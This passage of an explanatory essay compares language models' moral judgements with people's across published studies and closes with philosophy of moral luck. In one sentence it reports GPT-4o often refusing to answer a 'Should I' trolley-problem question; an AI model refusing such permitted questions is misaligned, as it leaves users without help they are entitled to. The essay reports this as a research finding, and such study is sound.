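| Breaking a rule to help someone | Changed only how prominent the averted harm was | Not varied | Varied only the agent's tie to the person helped |
| Reporting a crime | Four levels | Not varied | Four levels of closeness to the witness |
| Sharing a scarce treatment | Fixed within each illness | Not varied | Varied the patient's conduct and knowledge |
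| Workplace decisions | Fixed | Harm arrives sooner or later | Intention and knowledge not varied |

Researchers could quite easily vary severity, urgency and motive together when testing a language model. Four levels of severity, four levels of urgency and three motives make 48 versions of a story, so collecting 60 answers per version would produce 2,880 answers. That is a modest number for a model, whereas a study with 50 people per version would need 2,400 participants.

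### When a story spells out what is at stake

Sauter and Schirmer took ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and used GPT-4o to draft up to three variations of each. After checking the drafts by hand, they had 302 dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family".

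The study tested 22 models in November 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. The table gives the average shift for each company's models on the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations. The Mistral row includes OpenHermes and Zephyr, which other developers adapted from a Mistral model.

| Company | Models | Benefits stated | Suffering described | Close relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
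| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenHermes 2.5, Zephyr 7B | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
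| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 7B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

In the original stories, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it when the story stated the benefits, described the suffering or involved a close relationship. Across the full set of dilemmas, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and stated benefits had the largest effect on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions, responding more to suffering and relationships.

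Models that rarely broke the rule in the original stories were not noticeably harder to sway than more permissive models when the story added a reason to break it. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a line predicting each model's average probability of breaking the rule in the changed stories from its probability in the originals. If the stricter models had resisted the added details, the slope would have been above 1. The slopes were 1.07 for benefits, 0.87 for suffering and 0.89 for relationships, none of them clearly different from 1.

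It is less clear that the models were weighing the severity of the averted harm. Sauter and Schirmer meant to change only how prominent the benefits were, but the original hostage story doesn't mention further crimes, so mentioning them also gives the killing an extra benefit. The models might have responded to that benefit, or simply to the presence of a reason beside one of the options. All three variations favour breaking the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Adding equally long sentences in favour of *keeping* the rule would help show whether the models weigh reasons or just choose whichever option the story favours.

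The results for separate rules don't suggest that models hold more firmly to a rule when breaking it does more harm. Stating the benefits of breaking the rule made models 10 points more likely to kill, 13 points more likely to break a promise and less than one point more likely to cheat. But these dilemmas differ in much more than the harm caused. In a story about killing, the killing would usually save lives, so the harm averted may also be greater.

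These stories don't test how a model judges an agent, because the agent is "you" and the model picks an action instead of rating someone's wrongness or blame. Putting "your family" in danger changes the agent's ties and probably the agent's motive, but not what the agent intends or knows. Sauter and Schirmer also never combined two variations, so we can't tell whether a family tie matters less when the story also says that many lives are at stake, which would be a kind of discounting.

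Sensitivity to context appears to grow with a model's size. The shift for close relationships averaged 0.031 among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.107 among those with more than 100 billion. However, the second figure comes from just two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of theirs. Extra reasoning appears to make little difference, but that evidence also comes from only two models. When GPT-5.1 reasoned step by step before answering, its shifts changed by less than 1.5 points. The largest change for Qwen3 8B was a fall from 0.175 to 0.116 for stated benefits.

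Sauter and Schirmer could also adjust a model's sensitivity directly. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed dilemmas with and without an added detail, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the detail had changed its answer most. Adding a multiple of this average pattern, α, while the model processed a new dilemma made the detail count for more, and subtracting it made the detail count for less. For stated benefits, the line they fitted to 32 new dilemmas was

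shift = 0.089 + 0.022α

so the effect should disappear when α is about −4. The adjustment lowered scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. In this small model, then, the weight of a stated benefit is something a developer can largely choose. It would be a mistake to treat the weight found in one model as a fixed feature of how models judge.

### Do the same details move people?

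Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom read one version of each dilemma. The table compares the people's shifts with the average shift of all 22 models on the 108 dilemmas used above.

| Added detail | People | 95% confidence interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits stated | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Suffering described | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.06 |
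| Close relationship | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.05 |

In these figures, a close relationship has the largest effect on people and the smallest on models, and stated benefits show the reverse. The order for people is uncertain, though, because the three intervals overlap heavily. The models' averages also come from a larger set of dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas could explain some of the contrast. Most participants were young Europeans, and the instructions were to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this favoured emotion and loyalty over calculation. That is possible, but the experiments on people judging in a hurry give little reason to expect a large effect.

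They also tested whether the models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas shifted in the same places as people. For each dilemma, they classed the model's probability of choosing the rule-breaking action, and the share of people who chose it, as mostly breaking the rule (above 0.6), mostly keeping it (below 0.4) or ambiguous. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, in 13 of the 20 dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5 agreed in only seven, but its shifts correlated more strongly with people's than GPT-4o mini's did, both when the story stated benefits (0.52 against 0.40) and when it described suffering (0.61 against 0.50). GPT-4.1 agreed in half of the dilemmas, but its shifts for stated benefits had, if anything, a slight negative correlation with people's (−0.12).

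So agreement on the basic case does not guarantee agreement on which details should change the judgement. A developer who checked only the basic cases could easily pick a model that responds to the wrong details. But the correlations are too imprecise to rank the models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to be at least about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and most of these correlations are smaller.

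The human data are also noisy. Only about 33 people read each version of a dilemma, so chance alone could make people's shifts vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of up to 0.12. The observed standard deviation was roughly 0.11 to 0.16, which leaves little room for real differences between dilemmas. Even a model that responded exactly as people do might therefore correlate poorly with these data. Recruiting several hundred people per dilemma would do more to settle the matter than testing extra models.

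When one story gave reasons to ban a controversial social media user, people became moderately more likely to choose the ban, but some models went from never choosing it to always choosing it. In another story, a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger. People became much more willing to disobey when the story emphasised the stakes, whereas the models' answers hardly changed. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat an explicit order as binding. If so, how much raising the stakes sways a model depends on what kind of rule weighs against acting.

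### A serious crime by a stranger or a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies severity more directly. In its cases, a witness sees an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Each crime has four levels of severity. The assaults, for example, range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones and puts the victim in hospital.

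The researchers asked three questions about each case: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? Sixteen combinations of severity and closeness, each worded 27 ways and paired with each of the three questions, made 1,296 prompts. They gave each prompt three times to six models, all since surpassed by newer ones: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

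All six models favoured reporting more often when the crime was worse, and less often when the witness was closer to the criminal. When asked what was right, every model favoured reporting in more than 90% of answers for a typical combination of severity and closeness. The models predicted much less reporting when asked what people do, and these answers varied far more with the crime and the relationship. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend who breaks into a house and steals the valuables, but that people don't. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers closer to what they called right than to what they expected of people.

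The question asked can therefore determine whether a relationship seems to matter. A model may have learned that people protect their relatives and still leave this out of its own verdicts. Asking for a prediction is a better way to learn how real witnesses behave, though the prediction could be wrong. As a check, four people judged 80 of the cases, but they said whether the witness *should* report the crime, not whether most witnesses would.

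The researchers varied severity and closeness independently, so they could also have tested whether a relationship matters less when the crime is worse. In the human experiment by Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, people were especially protective of those close to them when the offence was severe, so the relationship mattered more. Either pattern would be hard to detect in the models' answers about what is right, because those answers favour reporting almost every time. It would be easier to detect in the models' predictions about people, or in ratings from 0 to 100 instead of yes-or-no answers.

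As in Rottman and Young's experiments, severity here reflects the act as well as the outcome, because the worse assaults are also more violent. A model that favours reporting the beating may be responding to the injuries, to what the attack reveals about the attacker, or both. To separate these, the researchers could have described the same punch each time and varied only whether the victim got a bruise or fell and fractured their skull. They would also have needed to ask how much the attacker was to blame, since a witness can have good reasons to report someone that are unrelated to fault, such as getting help for the victim.

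The researchers also counted morally loaded words in the models' explanations. Explanations of what is right used more words about fairness, while explanations of predictions about people used more words about loyalty. This fits the models' answers, but word counts don't show whether a consideration determined an answer, because a phrase like "loyalty is no excuse" counts as a mention of loyalty even though it dismisses it.

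### Holding a patient responsible without refusing treatment

Hosseini and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and varied one person's past behaviour. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful habits, while Patient B has drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. They tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Scout. They ran seven both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 set-ups. These models are newer than most of those in the other studies, but stronger ones have appeared since.

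On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated Patient B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Models that reasoned before answering also gave ratings close to people's for B's responsibility for the illness and for going without a kidney, while models that answered directly gave lower ratings. When B had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis, people and models held B less responsible for the illness and for going without a kidney, but about as responsible for the behaviour as when B had not stopped.

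People and models disagreed over who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose patient A, and most of the rest preferred to decide at random. Models chose A only 9.4% of the time when they reasoned first and 24.7% when they didn't. Most models almost always decided at random. Models also rated deciding on the basis of patient B's habits as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7).

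When a model rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random, it usually mentioned that responsibility in its written reasoning but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B in about a fifth of its answers, compared with only 3.2% of people.

The result resembles an override, in that the models remained critical of the patient but their opinion had little effect on the decision. Both patients need the kidney equally in every version, so it is impossible to tell whether the severity of the harm affected the decision. The models might have been just as willing to toss a coin when less was at stake, such as for the last appointment of the day.

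Hosseini and colleagues also tried two other treatments, and the results give a rough hint about severity. Models chose Patient A in 12% of answers about lung cancer, 16% about kidneys and 23% about hip replacements, which is the order we would expect if a threat to life made conduct matter less. However, the differences were not statistically significant across models, and a few models produced most of the rise for hips. Also, smoking in the hip case makes recovery from surgery harder but doesn't cause the illness, so a model might prefer Patient A simply because the operation is more likely to go well.

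Another set of stories varied what Patient B knew. B either knew that the habit could damage the kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way to find out. This made little difference to people's judgements. The models drew little distinction between the first two cases, but held B much less responsible when B had no easy way to find out. Among models that answered without reasoning, the share choosing Patient A fell from 37.4% when B knew to 12.6% when B couldn't easily have known. They were about as lenient when a person or an AI system had told B that the habit was safe.

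People cared surprisingly little about B's knowledge, given that an agent's beliefs had a large effect on blame in Cushman's burned-hand stories. Most adults have heard that smoking and heavy drinking are unhealthy, so participants may have doubted the story and assumed that B knew roughly what the risks were. Models may be more likely to accept the statement that B didn't know. The difference in sensitivity would then come partly from whether people and models took B to be unaware of the risks, and less from how much weight they gave to knowledge.

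The choice of word for responsibility also mattered. Models were fairly willing to call B responsible, but much less willing than people to say it was B's *fault* that B didn't get the kidney. A researcher who used only one of these words could conclude either that models judge patients much as people do or that they are far more forgiving.

### Harm this month or in a few years

Of the four studies, only *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* bears on urgency. It reports how 300 managers, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered dilemmas such as whether to lay off 50 employees. Much stronger models have since replaced these three. The number of people harmed and the severity of the harm are the same in every version of a dilemma, but some versions name the people affected, describe them as long-standing colleagues or make the harm happen sooner.

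In the main result for timing, the odds of choosing to prevent the harm were 52% higher when it would come soon (an odds ratio of 1.52). The odds are the chance of making that choice divided by the chance of not making it. The odds ratios for people (1.54) and models (1.49) were almost identical.

These numbers don't hold up well. According to the same preprint, 58% chose to prevent an immediate harm and 41% a delayed one, which gives an odds ratio of

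(0.58 / 0.42) / (0.41 / 0.59) ≈ 2.0

The statistical model adjusts for differences between participants and between scenarios, but such an adjustment usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, not closer. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. The methods section compares effects "this quarter" with effects over five years, while the results section compares 30 days with two to three years. Each manager supposedly saw only one version of each basic dilemma, yet judged 20 cases drawn from 15 dilemmas.

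Other parts of the preprint have similar faults. The unexplained share of variation is about a third in the abstract and nearly two thirds in the results. An analysis meant to explain a difference between people and models uses data from 133 people and no models. People's and models' answers varied by similar amounts overall partly because the researchers chose the models' randomness setting after seeing which one produced that match. With so many contradictions, 1.52 is not a usable estimate of how much timing matters, and the similarity between people and models needs a new test.

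Even a sound version of the same experiment would leave the effect of imminence uncertain, because a delay also gives employees time to find other work and the company time to change its plans. And as in the research on business ethics, the harm is something the decision would cause or allow. So we can't learn from the answers whether people or models would be more forgiving of a manager who broke a rule, or hurt someone else, because the danger was imminent.

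## How far model judgements can be trusted as evidence

A model's moral ratings can correlate closely with people's even if the model gives severity much less weight. In the invented blame ratings for the driver, people gave 1 for an accidental bruise, 4 for an accidental death, 6 for a deliberate bruise and 7 for a deliberate death. Suppose a model gives the same four cases 2, 3, 8 and 9. The correlation is 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. But when the harm is accidental, the model rates a death only one point above a bruise, while people rate it three points higher. The model also shows no discounting, because intention adds six points whether the cyclist gets a bruise or dies.

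A high correlation between model and human judgements can hide large differences between them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research by Matthew Grizzard's team, in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60.

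There is still a reasonable case for using models as raters. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, cite evidence that models can forecast the average effects of experimental treatments. But they also cite a comparison of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions and often exaggerated the effects. Model ratings may therefore correctly show that a death increases blame and still be a poor guide to discounting, which depends on the interaction *d*.

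A model can also agree with people's verdict while assessing the agent differently, so comparing verdicts alone can miss these differences. Wu and Dreher had five models rate a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Like people, the models rated the doctor's character higher after a report. But reporting barely changed people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others (−0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 6), while it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in a doctor who reported, but the models' hostility ratings showed no consistent change.

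### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

The text that models learn from probably includes many published vignettes and discussions of how people react to them. A model may therefore reproduce the usual reaction to a familiar story but respond quite differently from people to a new one. Researchers mostly want to use models for new stories, so agreement on familiar ones is weak evidence that the models can be trusted. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that we should expect models to handle text worded like their training data, but that similarly worded text can differ in meaning.

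Researchers took 30 scenarios from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios had correlated with people's at 0.95. They changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. For example, someone who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him". The 374 participants rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

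| Rater | Correlation with people, original acts | Correlation with people, reworded acts | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's ratings of the original acts correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the reworded acts. GPT-4o mini therefore matched people about as well as if it had ignored the rewording. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better, but Centaur's extra training on human responses made no visible difference.

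Some of the changes made the harm far less serious, so they also give a rough test of sensitivity to severity.

| Change to the act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving children in a car on a hot day for two seconds instead of two hours | −3.35 to −1.87 | −3.90 to −3.65 |
| Shaking a doll until its battery dies instead of nearly killing a baby | −3.49 to −1.62 | −4.00 to −3.46 |
| Lashing a pony with a blade of grass instead of a whip | −1.96 to −1.10 | −3.58 to −3.56 |

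The near-perfect correlations for the original acts were not good evidence of this kind of sensitivity, because people's average ratings of those acts were all below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rater who gave every bad act one low score and every good act one high score would have matched people's ratings with a correlation of about 0.99. Among the 14 bad acts alone, GPT-4o mini's correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.56.

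The test is harsh, since few real vignettes depend on a single letter. A model might also treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions warned that strange wording was not an error. People may have missed some changes too, since −1.87 seems too low for two seconds alone in a car. Still, the results support Schröder and colleagues' advice to check models against people's answers for every new application.

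Much stronger models than these four now exist and may well detect such changes more often, but responding as people do takes more than detecting what a sentence means. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at mimicking people, an effect that grew with each new generation of models.

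### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

GPT-4o mini mostly failed to respond to changes that should have mattered, but models can also respond to changes that should be irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested for this using 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them.

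A separate model edited the posts. Some edits changed a trivial detail such as the weather, some retold the story from a different point of view, and others added a persuasive sentence. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged the same post again. Persuasive sentences changed 10.8%, and a new point of view changed 24.3%.

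The original verdict made a large difference to how often an edit changed it.

| Original verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

The ranking is more believable than the exact percentages, which are doubtful. It makes sense that verdicts would be less stable when nobody has clearly done wrong. But "other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. If those changed 8.9% of the time and the rest changed at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%. They also give 30.2% elsewhere for "no one at fault".

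A changed verdict is not always a mistake. One of the persuasive sentences included the claim that the other person had "done this kind of thing before", which is relevant to that person's character. In another, the narrator denied doing anything wrong. This added no fact about the dispute, but it made the models slightly *more* likely to blame the narrator. Verdicts that change with the point of view are harder to classify, because the events stay the same but a reader might reasonably trust a neutral account more than one by someone defending their own behaviour.

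Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't give the edited posts to people, so we can't tell whether people would have judged them more consistently than the models did. A model meant to stand in for people should share their inconsistencies. People in the experiments by Geiser, Silver and Small answered differently depending on whether the question asked who deserved more punishment or who deserved less. A model unaffected by that wording would be a worse substitute for those participants, even though it might be a better judge.

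The way researchers ask for a verdict can matter even more than the way they tell the story. In a sample of 100 unedited posts, asking models to explain their reasoning before their verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o gave 99% utilitarian answers to the trolley problem when asked "Is it morally permissible…?" It had seemed much less utilitarian when asked "Should I…?", but only because it often refused to answer that version. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, similarly conclude that researchers need to adapt psychological tests designed for people before giving them to models.

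### Confident answers to unclear cases

Repeating an answer is also weak evidence that a model has a settled judgement. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of the Reddit disputes. But moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt that sets up the task, changed 39% of its verdicts in the sample of 100 posts. That sample had an unusually large share of unclear cases, which partly explains the high figure. Across all the disputes, any two of the four models agreed only about 71% of the time.

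Models can also give firm answers where people would be torn. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study by Hosseini and others in which models chose between two patients who differed in traits such as age, health, drinking and number of dependents. People in earlier experiments often chose to flip a coin, but the models almost never did. The models also tended to focus on a single trait, such as drinking, while people balanced several.

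This seems to contradict the kidney experiment in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described earlier, in which most models almost always decided at random. The two studies used different stories and asked for the choice in different ways, and they may also have used different models, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. But reluctance to toss a coin can't be a general feature of language models. Tossing a coin also isn't always a sign of uncertainty, since models in the later study often did it because they judged equal treatment fairer, and such a judgement can be confident.

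Models can also fail to reproduce the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among people. In the data from Schröder and colleagues, people disagreed strongly about a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07. Someone who treated those ten ratings as coming from ten participants would wrongly conclude that people hardly disagreed about the campaign.

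### When the story has already picked out what matters

Writers of vignettes do part of the work of picking out the morally relevant facts for the judge. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that these writers leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal" and "save", and often end with a question that makes the dilemma explicit. Readers also assume that the details in a short story are there for a reason. If a four-sentence vignette about a road accident includes the cyclist's death, readers don't have to work out that the death is important.

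Kilov and colleagues tested six models on 12 published vignettes, asking them to identify what mattered morally, weigh it and reach a conclusion. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without an answer key. No model did worse than ordinary people on any part of the task, and four did better at identifying what mattered.

The researchers then used 12 new stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. Its estimated chance of beating a human answer on this point fell from about 53% with the published vignettes to 41% with the new stories. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

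These differences are modest, and the irrelevant details may not have caused them. The new stories also differed in wording and were unfamiliar to the models, and a different group of people compared the answers. The human answers were the best of several for each story, so they set a higher standard than a typical person's answers would. A clearer test would use a short and a long version of one story. The short version would state plainly that the passenger is bleeding to death, and the long version would mention it in the middle of a page about the traffic and the weather. If the passenger's condition affected a model's judgement only in the short version, its results with vignettes would be weak evidence of how it would judge a real accident report.

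Real disputes avoid some of this pre-selection, although their narrators also choose what to mention. In Chen, Shin and colleagues' (2026) *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2,159 people judged 135 disputes from the same Reddit forum. The researchers classified the severity of each dispute separately from who was at fault. Most participants then saw how other people had judged the dispute, or how certain those people were, and all participants judged it again.

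Severity had no consistent relationship with whether participants changed their verdict, lost confidence or became more confident. This analysis was exploratory, and the groups of disputes were small and uneven. It also measured how firmly people held their judgements, so severity may still have affected whom they blamed. Comparing models with people on the same disputes would raise the training-data problem again, because the posts date from 2020 or earlier and models may have been trained on both the posts and the verdicts underneath.

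### Matching the shifts as well as the averages

Close agreement between one model and human judgements does not guarantee that another model will agree as well. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, describes a study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured utilitarian answers. Researchers therefore have to check each model they want to use. Schröder and colleagues cite an objection that this removes the reason for using a model, because anyone who has to collect human answers for validation could use those answers instead.

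The objection is strongest for small experiments. With hundreds of versions of a story, researchers could test a random sample of them on people, check how well the model predicts those results, and use the model for the rest only if it does well. They could also use a model to find confusing wording or choose promising versions before recruiting anyone, a use Schröder and colleagues accept. Mistakes at that stage would waste some effort but wouldn't be reported as findings about people.

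Showing that a model weighs severity as people do would require new stories that vary severity, urgency and the agent separately. Sauter and Schirmer did not vary these separately when they compared models with people. In a story about the driver who runs a red light, the cyclist could get a bruise, a broken leg or a fatal injury. The passenger could have half an hour or six hours to live, with no ambulance available in either case, and the driver could be watching the road or reading a text message. People and models would read the same 12 versions, and separate groups of people would judge wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment.

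The model and people should be compared on how much their judgements change between versions. If a death adds three points of blame for people and one for the model, the model gives severity less weight than people do, however well its 12 averages correlate with theirs. With 200 people per version and a typical standard deviation of 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 0.25 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a three-point effect from a one-point effect, but not 1.0 from 0.7. Detecting a difference in discounting would take more people, because discounting is measured as an interaction, which combines the errors of four averages.

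Some versions should also include trivial edits, for both people and models, to show how much irrelevant changes affect each group's answers. Researchers should repeat the test with several stories, since a model could match people on one by luck. A model might match people on severity but not on urgency. Researchers could then use it to explore how people judge worse injuries, but would still need human participants to study emergencies.

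## Whether outcomes and emergencies ought to count

A language model that judged the careless driver exactly as people do would share any mistakes they make. Experiments can show that a cyclist's death makes people harsher on the driver, but not whether it should. That depends on what the driver deserves, which philosophers disagree about.

### The puzzle of moral luck

When the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, Williams expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, a reply to Williams, explained why ordinary blame seems to depend on luck anyway. Suppose two drivers have both neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs out in front of one of them, who can't stop in time and kills the child. The other gets home safely. Three claims about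 them are plausible:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control, so two people deserve the same blame if they differ only in things that neither could control.
2. The drivers differ only in whether a child ran out, which neither could control.
3. The driver who killed the child deserves more blame.

These claims can't all be true. Philosophers call the first the Control Principle, and everyday cases support it. If a woman steps on your toes, you will probably stop blaming her when you learn that somebody pushed her. But it is hard to give up the idea that the driver who killed the child deserves more blame. Nagel describes a parent who has left a baby in a running bath. Rushing upstairs, the parent knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if not. They know this before learning the outcome, so the difference isn't just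 a reaction to bad news.

Luck affects people's choices as well as the results, so holding people responsible only for their choices doesn't remove the problem. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and someone who left Germany and led a harmless life in Argentina might have become an officer if they had stayed. If luck can't make one person more blameworthy than another, we seem to have no grounds for condemning the officer more than the emigrant. Nagel thinks that if we apply the Control Principle consistently, we can blame people for almost nothing.

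Rudy Hiller (2016), in *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility*, argues that this paradox arises only if responsibility requires total control, and proposes that a fair opportunity is enough. This may explain why we can blame the officer, who presumably had some opportunity to refuse. But it doesn't obviously show how to compare the two drivers, since both had a fair opportunity to get their brakes checked.

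### Does the unlucky driver deserve more blame?

Many philosophers say that outcomes ought not to count. Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, separates how many things people are responsible for from how responsible they are. If two drivers are equally careless and only one kills someone, that driver is responsible for a death and the other isn't, but both are equally to blame. David Enoch compares this with judging a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether the coach chose well, given the players' chances of scoring, without waiting to see whether the ball goes in.

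Zimmerman would ignore luck in circumstances as well as luck in results. If George kills a man who insulted him, and Georg would have done the same but was deaf and never heard the insults, Zimmerman thinks they are equally blameworthy. Most of us would find that hard to accept, but someone who ignores only luck in results has to explain why the two kinds of luck differ.

In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman uses this difficulty to argue that results matter. Three assassins have made the same careful plans. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't fire, Off-Target fires but a bird catches the bullet, and Bullseye kills the victim. Hartman thinks Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, although only luck kept Sneezy from firing. If luck can affect blame in that comparison, that is some evidence that it also makes Bullseye more blameworthy than Off-Target.

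But it isn't clear that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, who was also about to kill someone and stopped only because of an allergy. Circumstances seem to matter more in the case of the camp officer and the man in Argentina. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that pair is much less like a bullet that hits and a bullet that misses, so using it makes the analogy's starting point more convincing but weakens the analogy itself.

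Philosophers who think results matter don't have to say that the driver who killed the child is a worse person than the lucky driver. Hartman says he is more blameworthy for what happened but has the same moral worth. On this view, people who blame the two drivers equally have confused equal moral worth with equal blameworthiness.

How might results and fault combine? Nagel suggests that our judgements in cases of negligence and attempted crimes roughly follow a product:

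culpability = fault × seriousness of the outcome

Suppose we score fault as 0 for a careful driver, 1 for a driver who hasn't checked the brakes and 3 for a drunk driver. We score seriousness as 1 for a near miss and 4 for a death, and multiply the two scores to get culpability. Compared with a near miss, a death then adds nothing to the careful driver's culpability, three points to the second driver's and nine to the drunk driver's. In the formula for judgement, *d* would be positive, because fault counts for more when someone dies.

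Nagel says that people judge blame by the product of fault and severity, but he thinks that this looks irrational on reflection. Michael Otsuka defends a similar view, on which a bad result can make people more blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether, for example by driving carefully. Someone can therefore accept that results matter and still deny that severity ever makes up for a complete absence of fault.

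### Equal blame, different consequences

A compromise is to blame people who are equally at fault equally, but let the results affect how they should feel and what they should do afterwards. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. We would expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander and perhaps to want to make amends, even though nobody should blame them. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take more responsibility for the harm we cause than justice requires. Critics reply that the compromise leaves out part of what we think about careless drivers, because we also judge the one who killed someone more blameworthy.

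It is also unclear why punishment should depend on luck. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter sentence because the intended harm happened not to occur, if the criminal was just as dangerous and wicked as one who succeeded. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many US states have drawn on, recommends the same punishment for attempted and completed crimes in at least some cases.

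The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that we could think of the usual practice as a lottery. Suppose two drivers each take a 1% risk of killing someone, and the sentence for killing is ten years. Before they set off, each faces an expected sentence of

0.01 × 10 years = 0.1 years

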